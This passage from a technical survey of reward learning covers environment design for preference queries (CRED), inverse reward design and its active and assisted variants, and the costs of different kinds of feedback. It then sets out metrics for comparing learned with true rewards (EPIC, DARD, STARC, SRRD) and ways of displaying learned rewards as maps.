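| Random trajectories, fixed environment | 4.43 | 0.33 |
| Trajectories near the current best guess, fixed environment | 6.32 | 0.62 |
| Counterfactual reasoning without environment design | 4.54 | 1.72 |
| Best-guess trajectories with environment design | 4.77 | 3.49 |

CRED converged within 15 questions, while random trajectories took about 25 and sometimes did not converge. The results varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation for CRED in the gridworld was 6.58), and Tung and colleagues report that CRED's lead over all the other methods was statistically significant only in the gridworld.

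Neither half of the method helped much alone, and on the street map each half did worse than both of the simple methods, probably because each half depends on the other. Different weights produce different routes only if the map has routes that they rank differently, and a well-designed map doesn't help if both trajectories follow the same best guess.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the extended version, has three tasks. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing game, the learner sets the strength of the wind. In the tabletop task, a robot carries coffee across a cluttered table, and the learner arranges the objects. In the navigation task, the learner changes the surfaces of streets. The score is the correlation between the true and estimated rewards over a grid of feature values. CRED reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 respectively. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions in Lunar Lander and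 10 in the tabletop task. In navigation, it took about 16 questions to converge, because preferences over several terrains are harder to tell apart. The best-guess method levelled off at around 0.6 and stopped finding informative questions after about 8 questions.

The researchers also gave the other methods as many random environments as CRED had evaluated, which is the fairest test of whether choosing the environment helps. CRED did better than all of these methods, except in the navigation task, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive. This is probably because they didn't have to reach the goal and so covered a wider range of features. Unlike a simulated person, a real person may find such aimless routes harder to compare than sensible ones.

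### The user study

Tung and colleagues tested this with 25 people recruited on a university campus. Each person used three methods in both the tabletop and navigation tasks, in random order, and answered six questions per method and task. The researchers told participants to prefer that the robot avoid passing over electronics in the tabletop task and avoid asphalt in the navigation task, even though grass might use more energy. Participants saw the trajectories as arrows on a picture of the scene. Afterwards they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, and rated how easy it had been to choose, from 1 to 7. The table shows the medians.

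| | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Best guess, fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the true reward, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

All of CRED's leads were statistically significant except its lead in tabletop accuracy over random trajectories. The ease ratings fit the theory, since CRED compares two routes that each make sense for someone.

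The study is weaker evidence for environment design. No group saw counterfactual trajectories in random or fixed environments, so the questions could have been easier only because they showed sensible routes. The participants were also following instructions, which gave the researchers a true reward to score answers against. People with preferences of their own may be less consistent.

### A written reward as evidence

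Engineers often write a reward function themselves, watch what the robot does, and revise it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They call it a proxy, and assume that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy if it leads to good behaviour, by the true reward, in the environments the designer had in mind:

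P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces there).

In their example, a designer tests a robot on dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in those tests, so the posterior remains uncertain about that weight. A robot that takes the proxy literally may drive through lava, while one that plans for the worst case among reward functions sampled from the posterior goes around it. This caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. One of their approximations is the closest link to demonstrations. In it, the robot works out how it would behave under the proxy, then runs maximum-entropy inference as if a person had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

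### Choosing questions for the designer

A robot could ask the designer questions instead of avoiding everything unfamiliar. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) keep the training environment fixed and choose which questions to ask. Each question offers a small set of reward functions, and the designer picks the one that produces the behaviour they like best.

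One example is an assistant that buys flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, but forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one. Her finished reward shows only that the $7 flight is best. The learner therefore offers her two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would make the assistant buy a $6 flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight but picks the second reward, which reveals that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

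Comparison questions can reveal more than watching the best behaviour in one environment. A perfectly rational designer who names the best of five candidate rewards can give only 5 different answers, while a series of pairwise questions can reveal any of 120 rankings. In simulations with flights and a 10-by-10 grid, randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret in new environments than repeatedly asking for the best reward overall, after as few as five questions. Choosing the questions by expected information gain worked better than choosing them at random. In another type of question, the designer sets the weights of a few features while the learner fixes the rest, which might suit an interface with sliders. The designers in these tests were all simulated.

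Mindermann and colleagues point out that questions about the training environment can't reveal the weight of a feature that isn't in it, and they suggest designing environments as a possible remedy.

### Searching for environments where the proxy fails

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the learner chooses the environments and the designer writes the reward. The designer starts with a proxy reward that works in a first environment. The learner updates its posterior using the model from inverse reward design, then proposes the environment with the highest expected information gain. The designer sees how the robot behaves there and revises the proxy. The revised proxy can cover all the environments so far or only the new one. Earlier work had found that covering only one environment at a time was less of a burden for designers.

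The learner doesn't look for failures directly, but it picks environments where plausible rewards disagree, and the current proxy is likely to fail there.

The test task is a simplified motorway where a car must merge into the left lane among two other vehicles and two traffic cones. The reward has six features, such as speed, control effort and closeness to other cars. There were about 274,000 possible layouts for development and a separate set of about 91,000 for testing, in which the other cars were closer. With simulated designers, choosing layouts by the information rule led to lower regret than choosing random layouts or the most crowded ones. The posterior's average reward also did better than the designer's latest proxy, so tracking uncertainty helped even after the designer had finished revising.

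Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds. Their true rewards were unknown, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, speeding or leaving the road. The information rule led to the fewest violations on average. Crowded layouts tended to repeat problems the experts had already fixed, while the information rule revealed less obvious ones, including a crash on a nearly empty road. In several other environments, the car narrowly missed an obstacle. Experts rated this behaviour as poor, but a search for rule violations would have overlooked it because it broke none of the seven rules.

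Each proposal took about four minutes of computing, because the learner had to plan for 500 sampled rewards in each of 64 candidate layouts, or 32,000 planning problems. The method also needs a simulator and a set of layouts that covers what the car will meet on the road, because the learner can't propose a layout with roadworks, for example, if the set contains none.

### What each kind of feedback reveals

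In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe all these kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories the person is asked to compare. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have shown. When someone corrects a robot arm by pushing it, the options are all the pushes the person could have made, and the learner works out how each would have changed the rest of the movement.

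They illustrate the difference with a small grid containing a rug and a goal. The reward has three unknown weights, for going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. If all the choices are optimal, each type of feedback rules out a different set of rewards:

- One comparison, between a path over the rug and a path around it, rules out the rewards under which going on the rug is good. It reveals nothing about the goal, because both paths end there.
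- One demonstration also rules out rewards under which dirtying the rug is good or reaching the goal is bad, since the person could have done either.
- One correction reveals about as much as the demonstration, except about the goal, because every corrected path still ends there.

A comparison gives at most one bit of information, while a demonstration that picks out one of 16 equally likely routes could give four. A correction may contain several comparisons. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) compares the corrected movement with the one it replaced. It also compares stretches of the robot's behaviour before the person stepped in, because the timing of a correction is informative.

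Bıyık and colleagues prove that a learner gains the most information by collecting demonstrations first and asking for comparisons afterwards, because it can aim its questions at whatever the demonstrations left uncertain. Their proof assumes that the learner doesn't influence the demonstrations, so it doesn't directly cover a learner that chooses environments. Jeon and colleagues let the learner choose among several gridworlds with different start and goal squares, and also found that demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were better for fine-tuning.

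### What each kind of feedback costs

Demonstrations usually take more physical effort than comparison questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared 12 people who answered comparison questions with 12 from an earlier study who corrected a robot by moving its arm. Average physical demand was 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for moving the arm, which wasn't a significant difference in such small groups. With physical demand left out, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. So the questions took less physical effort, but there is little sign that they took less thought. The difference in physical effort would presumably be smaller for a task like driving a simulated car, where a demonstration takes little strength.

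Demonstrations can also mislead in ways that comparisons don't. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do, so a car that faithfully copied their demonstrations would be too aggressive. They also suggest giving each question a penalty, such as the time it takes, and stopping when the expected information no longer outweighs that penalty.

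The wording of a question also affects how much effort it takes to answer. Merker and colleagues had the robot name the feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to a person, before each comparison. Naming the feature made the questions easier to answer, reduced the workload participants reported, and improved the learned reward. But some participants disliked it because they wanted to balance all the features themselves.

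## Scoring a recovered reward against the true one

Researchers have scored recovered rewards in many ways, including by the largest error on any square, correlation with the true reward, and regret. An estimate can do well on one of these scores and badly on another.

### Where the true reward comes from

A test needs a true reward to compare the estimate with. Usually the experimenter writes one down or draws one at random, and a program computes how a demonstrator with that reward would behave. The learner sees only this behaviour. Villin and colleagues, for example, drew the value of each goal in their mazes at random between 0 and 1, and Bajgar and colleagues drew a separate value for every square of their second grid from a normal distribution.

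A test with a simulated demonstrator is easier than real use because the demonstrator usually behaves exactly as the learner assumes. If the experimenter also draws the true reward from the learner's prior, then the prior is correct too.

With human demonstrators, nobody knows the true reward. Tung and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants what to prefer, and He and Dragan counted rule violations instead. For benchmarks, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* learning a stand-in reward from a large set of human data, then comparing it with rewards that other methods learned from less data. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and an estimate is within 0.1 of the stand-in, the estimate is within 0.15 of the true reward. This works for any score that obeys the triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do.

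### Errors in the numbers

The simplest score is the difference between the true and estimated rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) measures this in two standard ways, by the largest error and by the square root of the sum of squared errors. It adds up the error over all rounds, so a learner must also be quick to score well.

The raw error between a recovered reward and the true one can be misleading because many different reward functions express the same preferences. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large number makes the error huge without changing how the reward ranks any two policies. Conversely, the error between a reward and its exact opposite is very small if all their values are near zero.

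Suppose an environment has three states with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner estimates 10, 15 and 20. Every estimate is off by at least 10, but subtracting 10 and then dividing by 10 gives the true rewards exactly. Amin and Singh therefore rescale both rewards to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them. By their definition, an algorithm identifies the reward to within ε if, for every non-constant true reward, the two rescaled rewards differ by at most ε in every state.

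Villin and colleagues remove only the additive constant. Their reward error is

min over c of ‖θ* − θ + c·1‖,

where θ* and θ are the true and estimated weights, 1 is a vector of ones, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. In the three-state example, the best constant leaves errors of −4.5, 0 and 4.5, so the estimate of 10, 15 and 20 has a reward error of 6.4 instead of 0. This makes sense in their setting because the learner knows the demonstrator's temperature and can therefore recover the scale.

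Rescaling rewards to run from 0 to 1 has a weakness, because it depends only on the states with the lowest and highest values. If the true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1 and the learner estimates 0, 0.5 and 2, only the garden is wrong. But rescaling the estimates gives 0, 0.25 and 1, so only the porch looks wrong. In a large maze, one badly overrated square would squeeze all the other values together.

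### From errors to regret

Now suppose the learner estimates 0 for the cellar, 0.9 for the porch and 1 for the garden. The largest error is 0.4. If the garden is as easy to reach as the other two states and the agent can stay there, this error doesn't reduce the true reward the agent earns by planning with the estimate, because the garden is the best state under both rewards.

The error matters when the garden is harder to reach. Suppose the agent starts in the cellar and has to choose between two doors. One always leads to the porch. The other leads to the garden with probability 0.8 and otherwise back to the cellar. Wherever the agent ends up, it stays there forever. The garden door is better because it gives an average reward of 0.8 per step, while the porch door gives 0.5. An agent that relies on the estimate expects 0.9 from the porch, so it goes there and loses an average of 0.3 per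 step, which adds up to 2.7 with a discount factor of 0.9.

An agent that uses the estimate chooses the wrong door whenever the chance of reaching the garden is between 0.5 and 0.9. Outside that range, the error doesn't affect which door it chooses, so test environments without any choices in that range would never reveal the error.

Small errors can also add up over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If the estimated reward for every state is within 0.01 of the true reward, the estimated value of any policy is within 0.01 × 100 = 1 of its true value. The learner might undervalue the best policy by 1 and overvalue a worse one by 1, so its regret is at most 2. In general, if the largest error is ε and the discount factor is γ, the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

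The regret can be that high. Suppose the agent must choose between staying forever in a place worth 0.52 and one worth 0.5, and the learner estimates 0.51 for both. If the agent picks the worse place, it loses 0.02 × 100 = 2. That is small compared with a possible total of 100, but it is the entire difference between the best and worst choices in this environment.

### Posterior entropy

Bajgar and colleagues score the learner's posterior by its entropy. Low entropy means the posterior puts most of its probability on a narrow range of reward functions, but the true one may lie outside that range.

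In maze 2 from the first section, two trips to square y raised the probability of reward B to about 0.99, which leaves an entropy of 0.095 bits. The entropy would be the same if the true reward were A and the demonstrator had taken the wrong path twice.

Bajgar and colleagues note that minimising entropy is equivalent, on average, to maximising the log-probability of the true reward. But the equivalence can fail in unlucky cases like this one, and it assumes that the learner's model of the demonstrator is correct. Since the experimenter knows the true reward, they can report its log-probability directly. In the example, this is −0.02 bits if B is true and −6.4 bits if A is true.

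Entropy also depends on the units when rewards can take any value in a range. Measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars adds about 6.6 bits for every unknown reward, although the learner knows just as much. This doesn't affect comparisons between methods within one test, but it makes entropies from different papers hard to compare. Bajgar and colleagues also report the true return of a policy trained on the posterior, which shows whether the learner's confidence led to a good policy.

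### Training a new policy on the estimate

The most practical test is to train a policy on the learned reward and measure how much true reward it collects, or its regret. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method.

Testing a recovered reward requires training a new policy on it, because some algorithms, such as AIRL, train a policy while they learn the reward, and that policy can do well even if the reward is poor. Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of AIRL in PointMaze, a simulated task in which an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2, and the policies AIRL trained while learning the rewards did about as well, with −5.4 and −5.1. But new policies trained on the finished rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards were probably reasonable only along the paths that AIRL's own policies took, and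 a new policy tries different paths while it is learning.

The rollout method can make a good reward look bad if training fails. It can also make a bad reward look good, as in a three-state example from Gleave and colleagues. The learner correctly rates the garden highest but wrongly prefers the cellar to the porch. An agent that can reach the garden goes there and has no regret. If someone later locks the garden, the agent goes to the cellar, the worst of the three.

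Tests in new environments catch more of these mistakes, but the experimenter must decide how to combine the results. Kleine Buening and colleagues average the returns over all the environments in a set. An average can hide a serious failure, because a learner with a regret of 50 in one environment and 0 in nine others has the same average regret as a learner with a regret of 5 in all ten. Villin and colleagues report the worst case, which would be 50 for the first learner and 5 for the second. But the worst case depends on a single environment, so adding one unusual maze can change the score greatly.

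Kleine Buening and colleagues use a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the demonstrator, which makes scores comparable across very different tasks. However, in an environment where random behaviour does almost as well as the demonstrator, a tiny difference in reward becomes a large difference in score.

### EPIC

Training policies takes a lot of computation, and trying them out can be dangerous in areas such as health care or driving. Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the two reward functions directly, using a score called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). EPIC and the later scores of this kind follow the same three steps:

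1. **Canonicalisation:** convert each reward to its canonical form, so that potential shaping makes no difference.
2. **Normalisation:** adjust for the size of each reward, so that its scale makes no difference.
3. **Distance:** measure how far apart the two results are.

A score like this is a pseudometric, which is like an ordinary distance except that two different rewards can have a distance of zero. We want that if the two rewards express the same preferences.

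For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, EPIC's canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S, A and S′ are a random state, action and next state, drawn independently. Potential shaping adds Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to the reward for the move. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s, which also rises by Φ(s), so Φ(s) cancels. It adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′, which rises by Φ(s′), so −γΦ(s′) cancels as well. The last term removes what is left over.

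EPIC then combines the second and third steps by computing the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a collection of moves called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

If a reward depends only on the current state, its canonical form is γ times the difference between the next state's reward and the average reward. In the three-state example, with equal weight on every move, EPIC distance therefore depends only on the correlation between the three estimated rewards and the three true ones. The estimate of 10, 15 and 20 has a correlation of 1 with the true reward, so its distance is 0. The estimate of 0, 0.9 and 1 has a correlation of 0.91 and a distance of 0.21.

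EPIC can detect differences between rewards that a rollout in one environment would miss. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a small grid with a dangerous edge. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same best route. If the agent sometimes slips, one reward makes it worth taking a less pleasant route further from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, whether or not the agent slips in the test environment.

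Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret that holds under any dynamics:

regret ≤ 16K ‖R‖ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. K is large if the coverage distribution gives little weight to moves that the best policies make. With three states, two actions and equal weight on every move, K is 18. For the estimate of 0, 0.9 and 1 with a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is roughly 400 or more, although no policy can collect more than 10. The result is useful because it shows regret must shrink to zero as the distance does, but the limit is too loose for judging how bad a distance of 0.21 is.

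The EPIC distance depends heavily on which moves are in the coverage distribution. In PointMaze, Gleave and colleagues calculated each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward using moves from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They designed one of the rewards, "Mirage", to make the score misleading. It matches the true reward everywhere except at one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a larger reward than the real goal.

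| Reward | EPIC, random moves | EPIC, expert moves | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
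| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a low distance went with good performance in both mazes. But Mirage looked almost perfect under random or expert moves, because neither policy often visits the spot where Mirage differs from the true reward. Mixing the two policies revealed the difference, because the expert moves lead around the wall and the random moves then stray from the path to the goal. Gleave and colleagues point out that any black-box test of a reward, including the rollout method, has this problem.

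They also tried two simpler distances. One correlates the total rewards of whole episodes, which goes wrong if episodes start in different places. It gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards in a task where an agent moves along a line. The other searches for the closest pair of equivalent rewards, and gave 0.58. The search took 31 hours for a set of comparisons that EPIC finished in under two hours.

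### DARD

EPIC's canonical form deliberately combines any state with any next state, including ones the agent can't reach in a single move, because the move might be possible under other dynamics. But this is a problem when the reward is a neural network trained only on real moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room, for which the network's reward is likely to be arbitrary.

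Their score, DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), replaces most of these impossible moves with possible ones. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state that the agent could reach from s in one move, and S″ is one that it could reach from s′. The normalisation and distance steps are the same as EPIC's.

Wulfe and colleagues tested this on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. Policies trained on the true reward and on one learned reward both had a return of 82, while a policy trained on another learned reward had a return of 33. Using moves from a random policy, EPIC put the better learned reward at a distance of 0.182 from the true reward and the worse one at 0.165, which is the wrong order. DARD put them in the right order, at 0.050 and 0.064.

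DARD needs a model of the dynamics, although a learned model usually worked nearly as well as the real one. It also assumes that the reward will be used under similar dynamics, so a low DARD distance in the demonstration environment is weak evidence that the reward will transfer to different dynamics. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD also does poorly when nearby moves have almost the same reward, as they do when a robot moves in tiny steps, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

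They give no upper bound on regret. Skalse and colleagues add that DARD can still depend on impossible moves, because S″ is a state that the agent can reach from s′ but not necessarily from S′. In their example, three states follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards that differ only on impossible moves have a DARD distance above zero, even though the agent's choices make no difference under either reward.

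### STARC

Skalse and colleagues started from what a distance should guarantee about regret. Their family of scores, STARC (standardised reward comparison), considers every pair of policies for which the estimate prefers the second to the first, or rates them equally. Switching from the first to the second may lose true reward. They divide this loss by the difference in true value between the best and the worst policy, and prove that the largest such loss lies between two multiples of the distance:

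L × d ≤ largest relative loss ≤ U × d,

where L and U are positive constants that don't depend on the two rewards. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small loss. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in that environment the same way. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other score with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

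EPIC doesn't have these guarantees. Its upper limit on regret depends on the size of the reward, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same. In the two-state example from the second section, potential shaping turned a reward of zero into one with values of up to 1, but every policy still earned the same. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies in an environment identically, if the rewards differ on moves that are impossible there. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance that ignores the dynamics can put a lower limit on regret, because in some environments the agent's actions have no effect.

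There are several STARC scores, with different formulas for each step. A convenient canonical form starts from any fixed policy π, such as choosing actions at random:

C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V is the value of following π under the reward R, and S′ is the next state after action a. This measures how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. It removes potential shaping, and it also ignores how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action, provided that the average stays the same. A typical score then divides each canonical reward by its size, the square root of the sum of squares, and measures the distance between the results in the same way. The distance runs from 0 to 2.

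Suppose the agent in the three-state example can move from any state to any other in one step, or stay where it is. The STARC distance between the true reward and the estimate of 0, 0.9 and 1 is then 0.43, twice the EPIC distance. It is this large even though the best policy under the estimate, going to the garden, has no regret, because STARC also covers agents that haven't found the best policy. Suppose an agent goes to the garden 80% of the time and to the cellar otherwise. Going to the porch every time would raise its estimated reward from 0.8 to 0.9 per step, but lower its true reward from 0.8 to 0.5. Switches of this kind can lose up to 0.4 per step, the same as the estimate's largest error on any state.

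The STARC distance depends on the environment. If nobody can reach the porch, only the cellar and the garden matter. The true and estimated rewards agree on both, so the distance is 0.

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 scores on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, measuring how well each score correlated with the regret of the best policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and above 0.856 for the STARC score. Using absolute values instead of squares for the size and the distance raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. This choice mattered even more for the other scores. EPIC's correlation fell to 0.052 when the size and the distance both used the largest value instead of squares.

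In large environments, the experimenter has to estimate the distance from samples, which can inflate it. In Reacher, the estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, which should have a distance of 0, and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward, which should have a distance of 2. The five rewards in the test still came out in the expected order, so a sampled STARC distance is more useful for ranking recovered rewards than for judging one on its own.

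### Rewards known for only some moves

EPIC and DARD also become unreliable when the data include few of the moves that their formulas need. A 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 combinations of a starting square and a next square, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) took a reward of 1 for every move between eight states and added random potential shaping. The canonical value of each move should be 0. EPIC gave 0 every time when the data included all the moves, but its results had a standard deviation of 2.84 when a third of the moves were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

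Nyanhongo and colleagues' own score, SRRD (sparsity resilient reward distance), adds four more averages to the canonical form. Most of its averages use moves that follow the environment's dynamics, so the data are more likely to contain those moves. They prove that regret goes to zero as the exact SRRD distance goes to zero. In their tests, from gridworlds to the video game StarCraft II, SRRD was better than EPIC and DARD at recognising when two inferred rewards came from the same agent.

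They also criticise STARC because its canonical form requires a value function, and calculating one can take about as much work as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. This objection is reasonable for large problems, but it matters much less for the small grids in which researchers have tested most rules for choosing environments, because exact values take almost no time to calculate there.

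### Which scores suit identification and which suit transfer

If the goal is to identify what the demonstrator wants, the score should ignore only the differences that no choice of environments could reveal. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh's rescaled error does this and also shows which states have the wrong reward. If the learner knows the temperature, the score should also count errors in scale, so Villin and colleagues' reward error is more suitable. EPIC suits rewards that may also depend on the next state, if the coverage distribution includes a wide range of moves and the reward's values on unusual moves can be trusted. For a posterior, the log-probability of the true reward is a better score than entropy.

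STARC is less suitable for identification because it applies to one environment at a time. If two rewards rank all policies the same way in the demonstration environment, their STARC distance there is 0, even if they would lead to opposite behaviour elsewhere.

If the goal is transfer, this dependence on the environment is an advantage. The most direct score is the average and worst-case regret of policies newly trained on the recovered reward in environments the learner has never observed. The experimenter can also calculate a STARC distance in each environment to tell whether a poor result comes from the reward or from the training. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances particularly for offline evaluation, when a dataset already contains the true rewards and the experimenter doesn't want to train a policy.

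Reporting one score of each kind, as Villin and colleagues do, is useful. An estimate with a large reward error but little regret is good enough for the test environments, but it may fail when someone adds a door like the one to the garden.

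## Displaying and comparing learned rewards

A single score can't show which squares the learner got wrong, so researchers also draw the recovered reward. These drawings can mislead, because rewards that lead to the same behaviour can look completely different, and one picture can't show a whole posterior.

### Heat maps of the average reward

The simplest display for a grid is a heat map that colours each square by its average reward under the posterior. Kleine Buening and colleagues drew their lava mazes this way. They rescaled the estimates to between 0 and 1, rounded them to one decimal place, and used a colour scale from black at 0 through red at 0.5 to white at 1. The true rewards are −1 for lava, 0 for ordinary floor and 1 for a goal, so a perfect estimate would show black lava, red floor and white goals.

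A reader can quickly see from the map which goals the learner has found, but not which rewards are positive. The map's values also aren't safe for training an agent if the episode ends at a goal, because a reward of 0.5 per step on ordinary floor would make the agent wander forever.

If the rescaling uses each estimate's own minimum and maximum, the same colour can represent different rewards on different maps. Suppose an early estimate runs from −0.2 to 0.8 and a later one from −1 to 1. A square with an estimated reward of 0 is rescaled to 0.2 on the first map and 0.5 on the second, although its estimated reward hasn't changed.

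An average also hides uncertainty. An average of 0 can mean that the learner assigns nearly all its probability to ordinary floor, or that it assigns equal probability to lava and a goal. A square keeps its prior average if the demonstrations give no information about it, so an unexplored corner can look the same as explored floor.

For the random mazes, Kleine Buening and colleagues also inferred a reward map from each of eight mazes separately, then combined the maps by taking either the average or the highest value on each square. Suppose a goal has a value of 1 on one map and 0.5 on the other seven. The average is 0.56, so the goal almost disappears. Taking the highest value keeps the goal at 1 but also keeps every accidental overestimate.

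### Distributions and maps of information gain

Bajgar and colleagues display the uncertainty in the learned rewards. Their first grid has only three unknown rewards, for mud, water and lava, so they plot a distribution for each beside a map of the true rewards. Their second grid, where every square has its own reward, would need 49 such plots.

Showing a separate distribution for each unknown reward leaves out how the rewards depend on each other. Suppose the learner starts with every value from −100 to 0 equally likely for both mud and water, then finds out only that mud is better than water. The average reward becomes −33 for mud and −67 for water, but both distributions still cover the whole range. A reader who treated them as independent would conclude that water has a 1 in 6 chance of being better, though the learner has ruled that out. A scatter plot of mud against water, with one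 point for each sampled reward, would show the dependence.

The same figure maps the expected information gain from each starting square. In the example, the bottom-right corner has the highest gain, and most of the information is concentrated in a few squares. A high gain means that the whole demonstration from that square is likely to be informative, though the learner may already know the reward of the square itself. The map therefore doesn't show each square's reward or the uncertainty about it. A low gain can mean that the learner can already predict the demonstrator's choices from there, or that those choices don't depend on the unknown rewards, as in the jail. The map goes out of date after each demonstration because the posterior changes.

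### Maps of where a retrained policy goes

Villin and colleagues colour each maze square by how much time a policy trained on the estimated reward spends there. Stars mark the goals, and the true rewards are written beside them. The colours show behaviour, although the result looks much like a map of reward. A worthless square gets some colour if the agent has to cross it, and a valuable goal can remain uncoloured if another is easier to reach. In a 100-step episode, an agent that reaches a goal in four moves and then waits there spends 96% of its time on that square, so its route would barely show on an ordinary colour scale.

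These maps show whether a reward leads to sensible behaviour in a particular maze. An advantage over reward maps is that equivalent rewards produce the same behaviour and therefore the same map.

### One preference, several pictures

One colour per square can't show a reward that depends on the move. Gleave and colleagues divide each square into four triangles, one for each direction the agent can move, and add a circle in the middle for staying still. Two of their grids look quite different in this display, but one is a rescaled and shaped version of the other, so the EPIC distance between them is 0.

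A corridor of five squares shows how this can happen. The agent moves one square left or right, except in square 1, where it can only go right. It gets a reward of 1 for entering square 5, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. Potential shaping adds Φ(s) − 0.9Φ(s′) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

Version A uses a potential of 2 in square 3 and 0 elsewhere. In Version B, the potential of each square is the negative of the value of the best route from it, which gives −0.729, −0.81, −0.9 and −1 for squares 1 to 4. In both versions, the potential of square 5 is 0 because the episode ends there.

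| Move | Original | Version A | Version B | Canonical form of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | −1.8 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 4 to 3 | 0 | −1.8 | −0.19 | −0.28 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.07 |

A heat map of version A would draw attention to square 3, because leaving it in either direction gives twice the reward of reaching the end. In version B, the goal is not visible, because every move to the right has a reward of 0 and every move to the left has a small penalty.

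In all three versions, the best behaviour is to keep moving right. From square 3, the return in version A is 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 for going straight to the end and 2.729 for stepping back to square 2 first, a difference of 0.171. The difference is the same under the original reward (0.9 − 0.729) and in version B, where it comes entirely from the penalty for stepping back.

The last column is the canonical form used in STARC, with random movement as the fixed policy. All three versions produce the same numbers, so maps of the canonical form can be compared directly. The numbers increase towards the end of the corridor, but a reader can't tell from them that the original was a single reward of 1.

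### Simplifying a reward before drawing it

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search for the equivalent reward that is easiest to read. They adjust the potential by gradient descent to minimise a loss. One type of loss favours sparse rewards by averaging |r| or log(1 + |r|) over the moves. Another favours smooth rewards by penalising changes from one step to the next. The method only has to evaluate the learned reward on each move, so it works with any kind of reward model.

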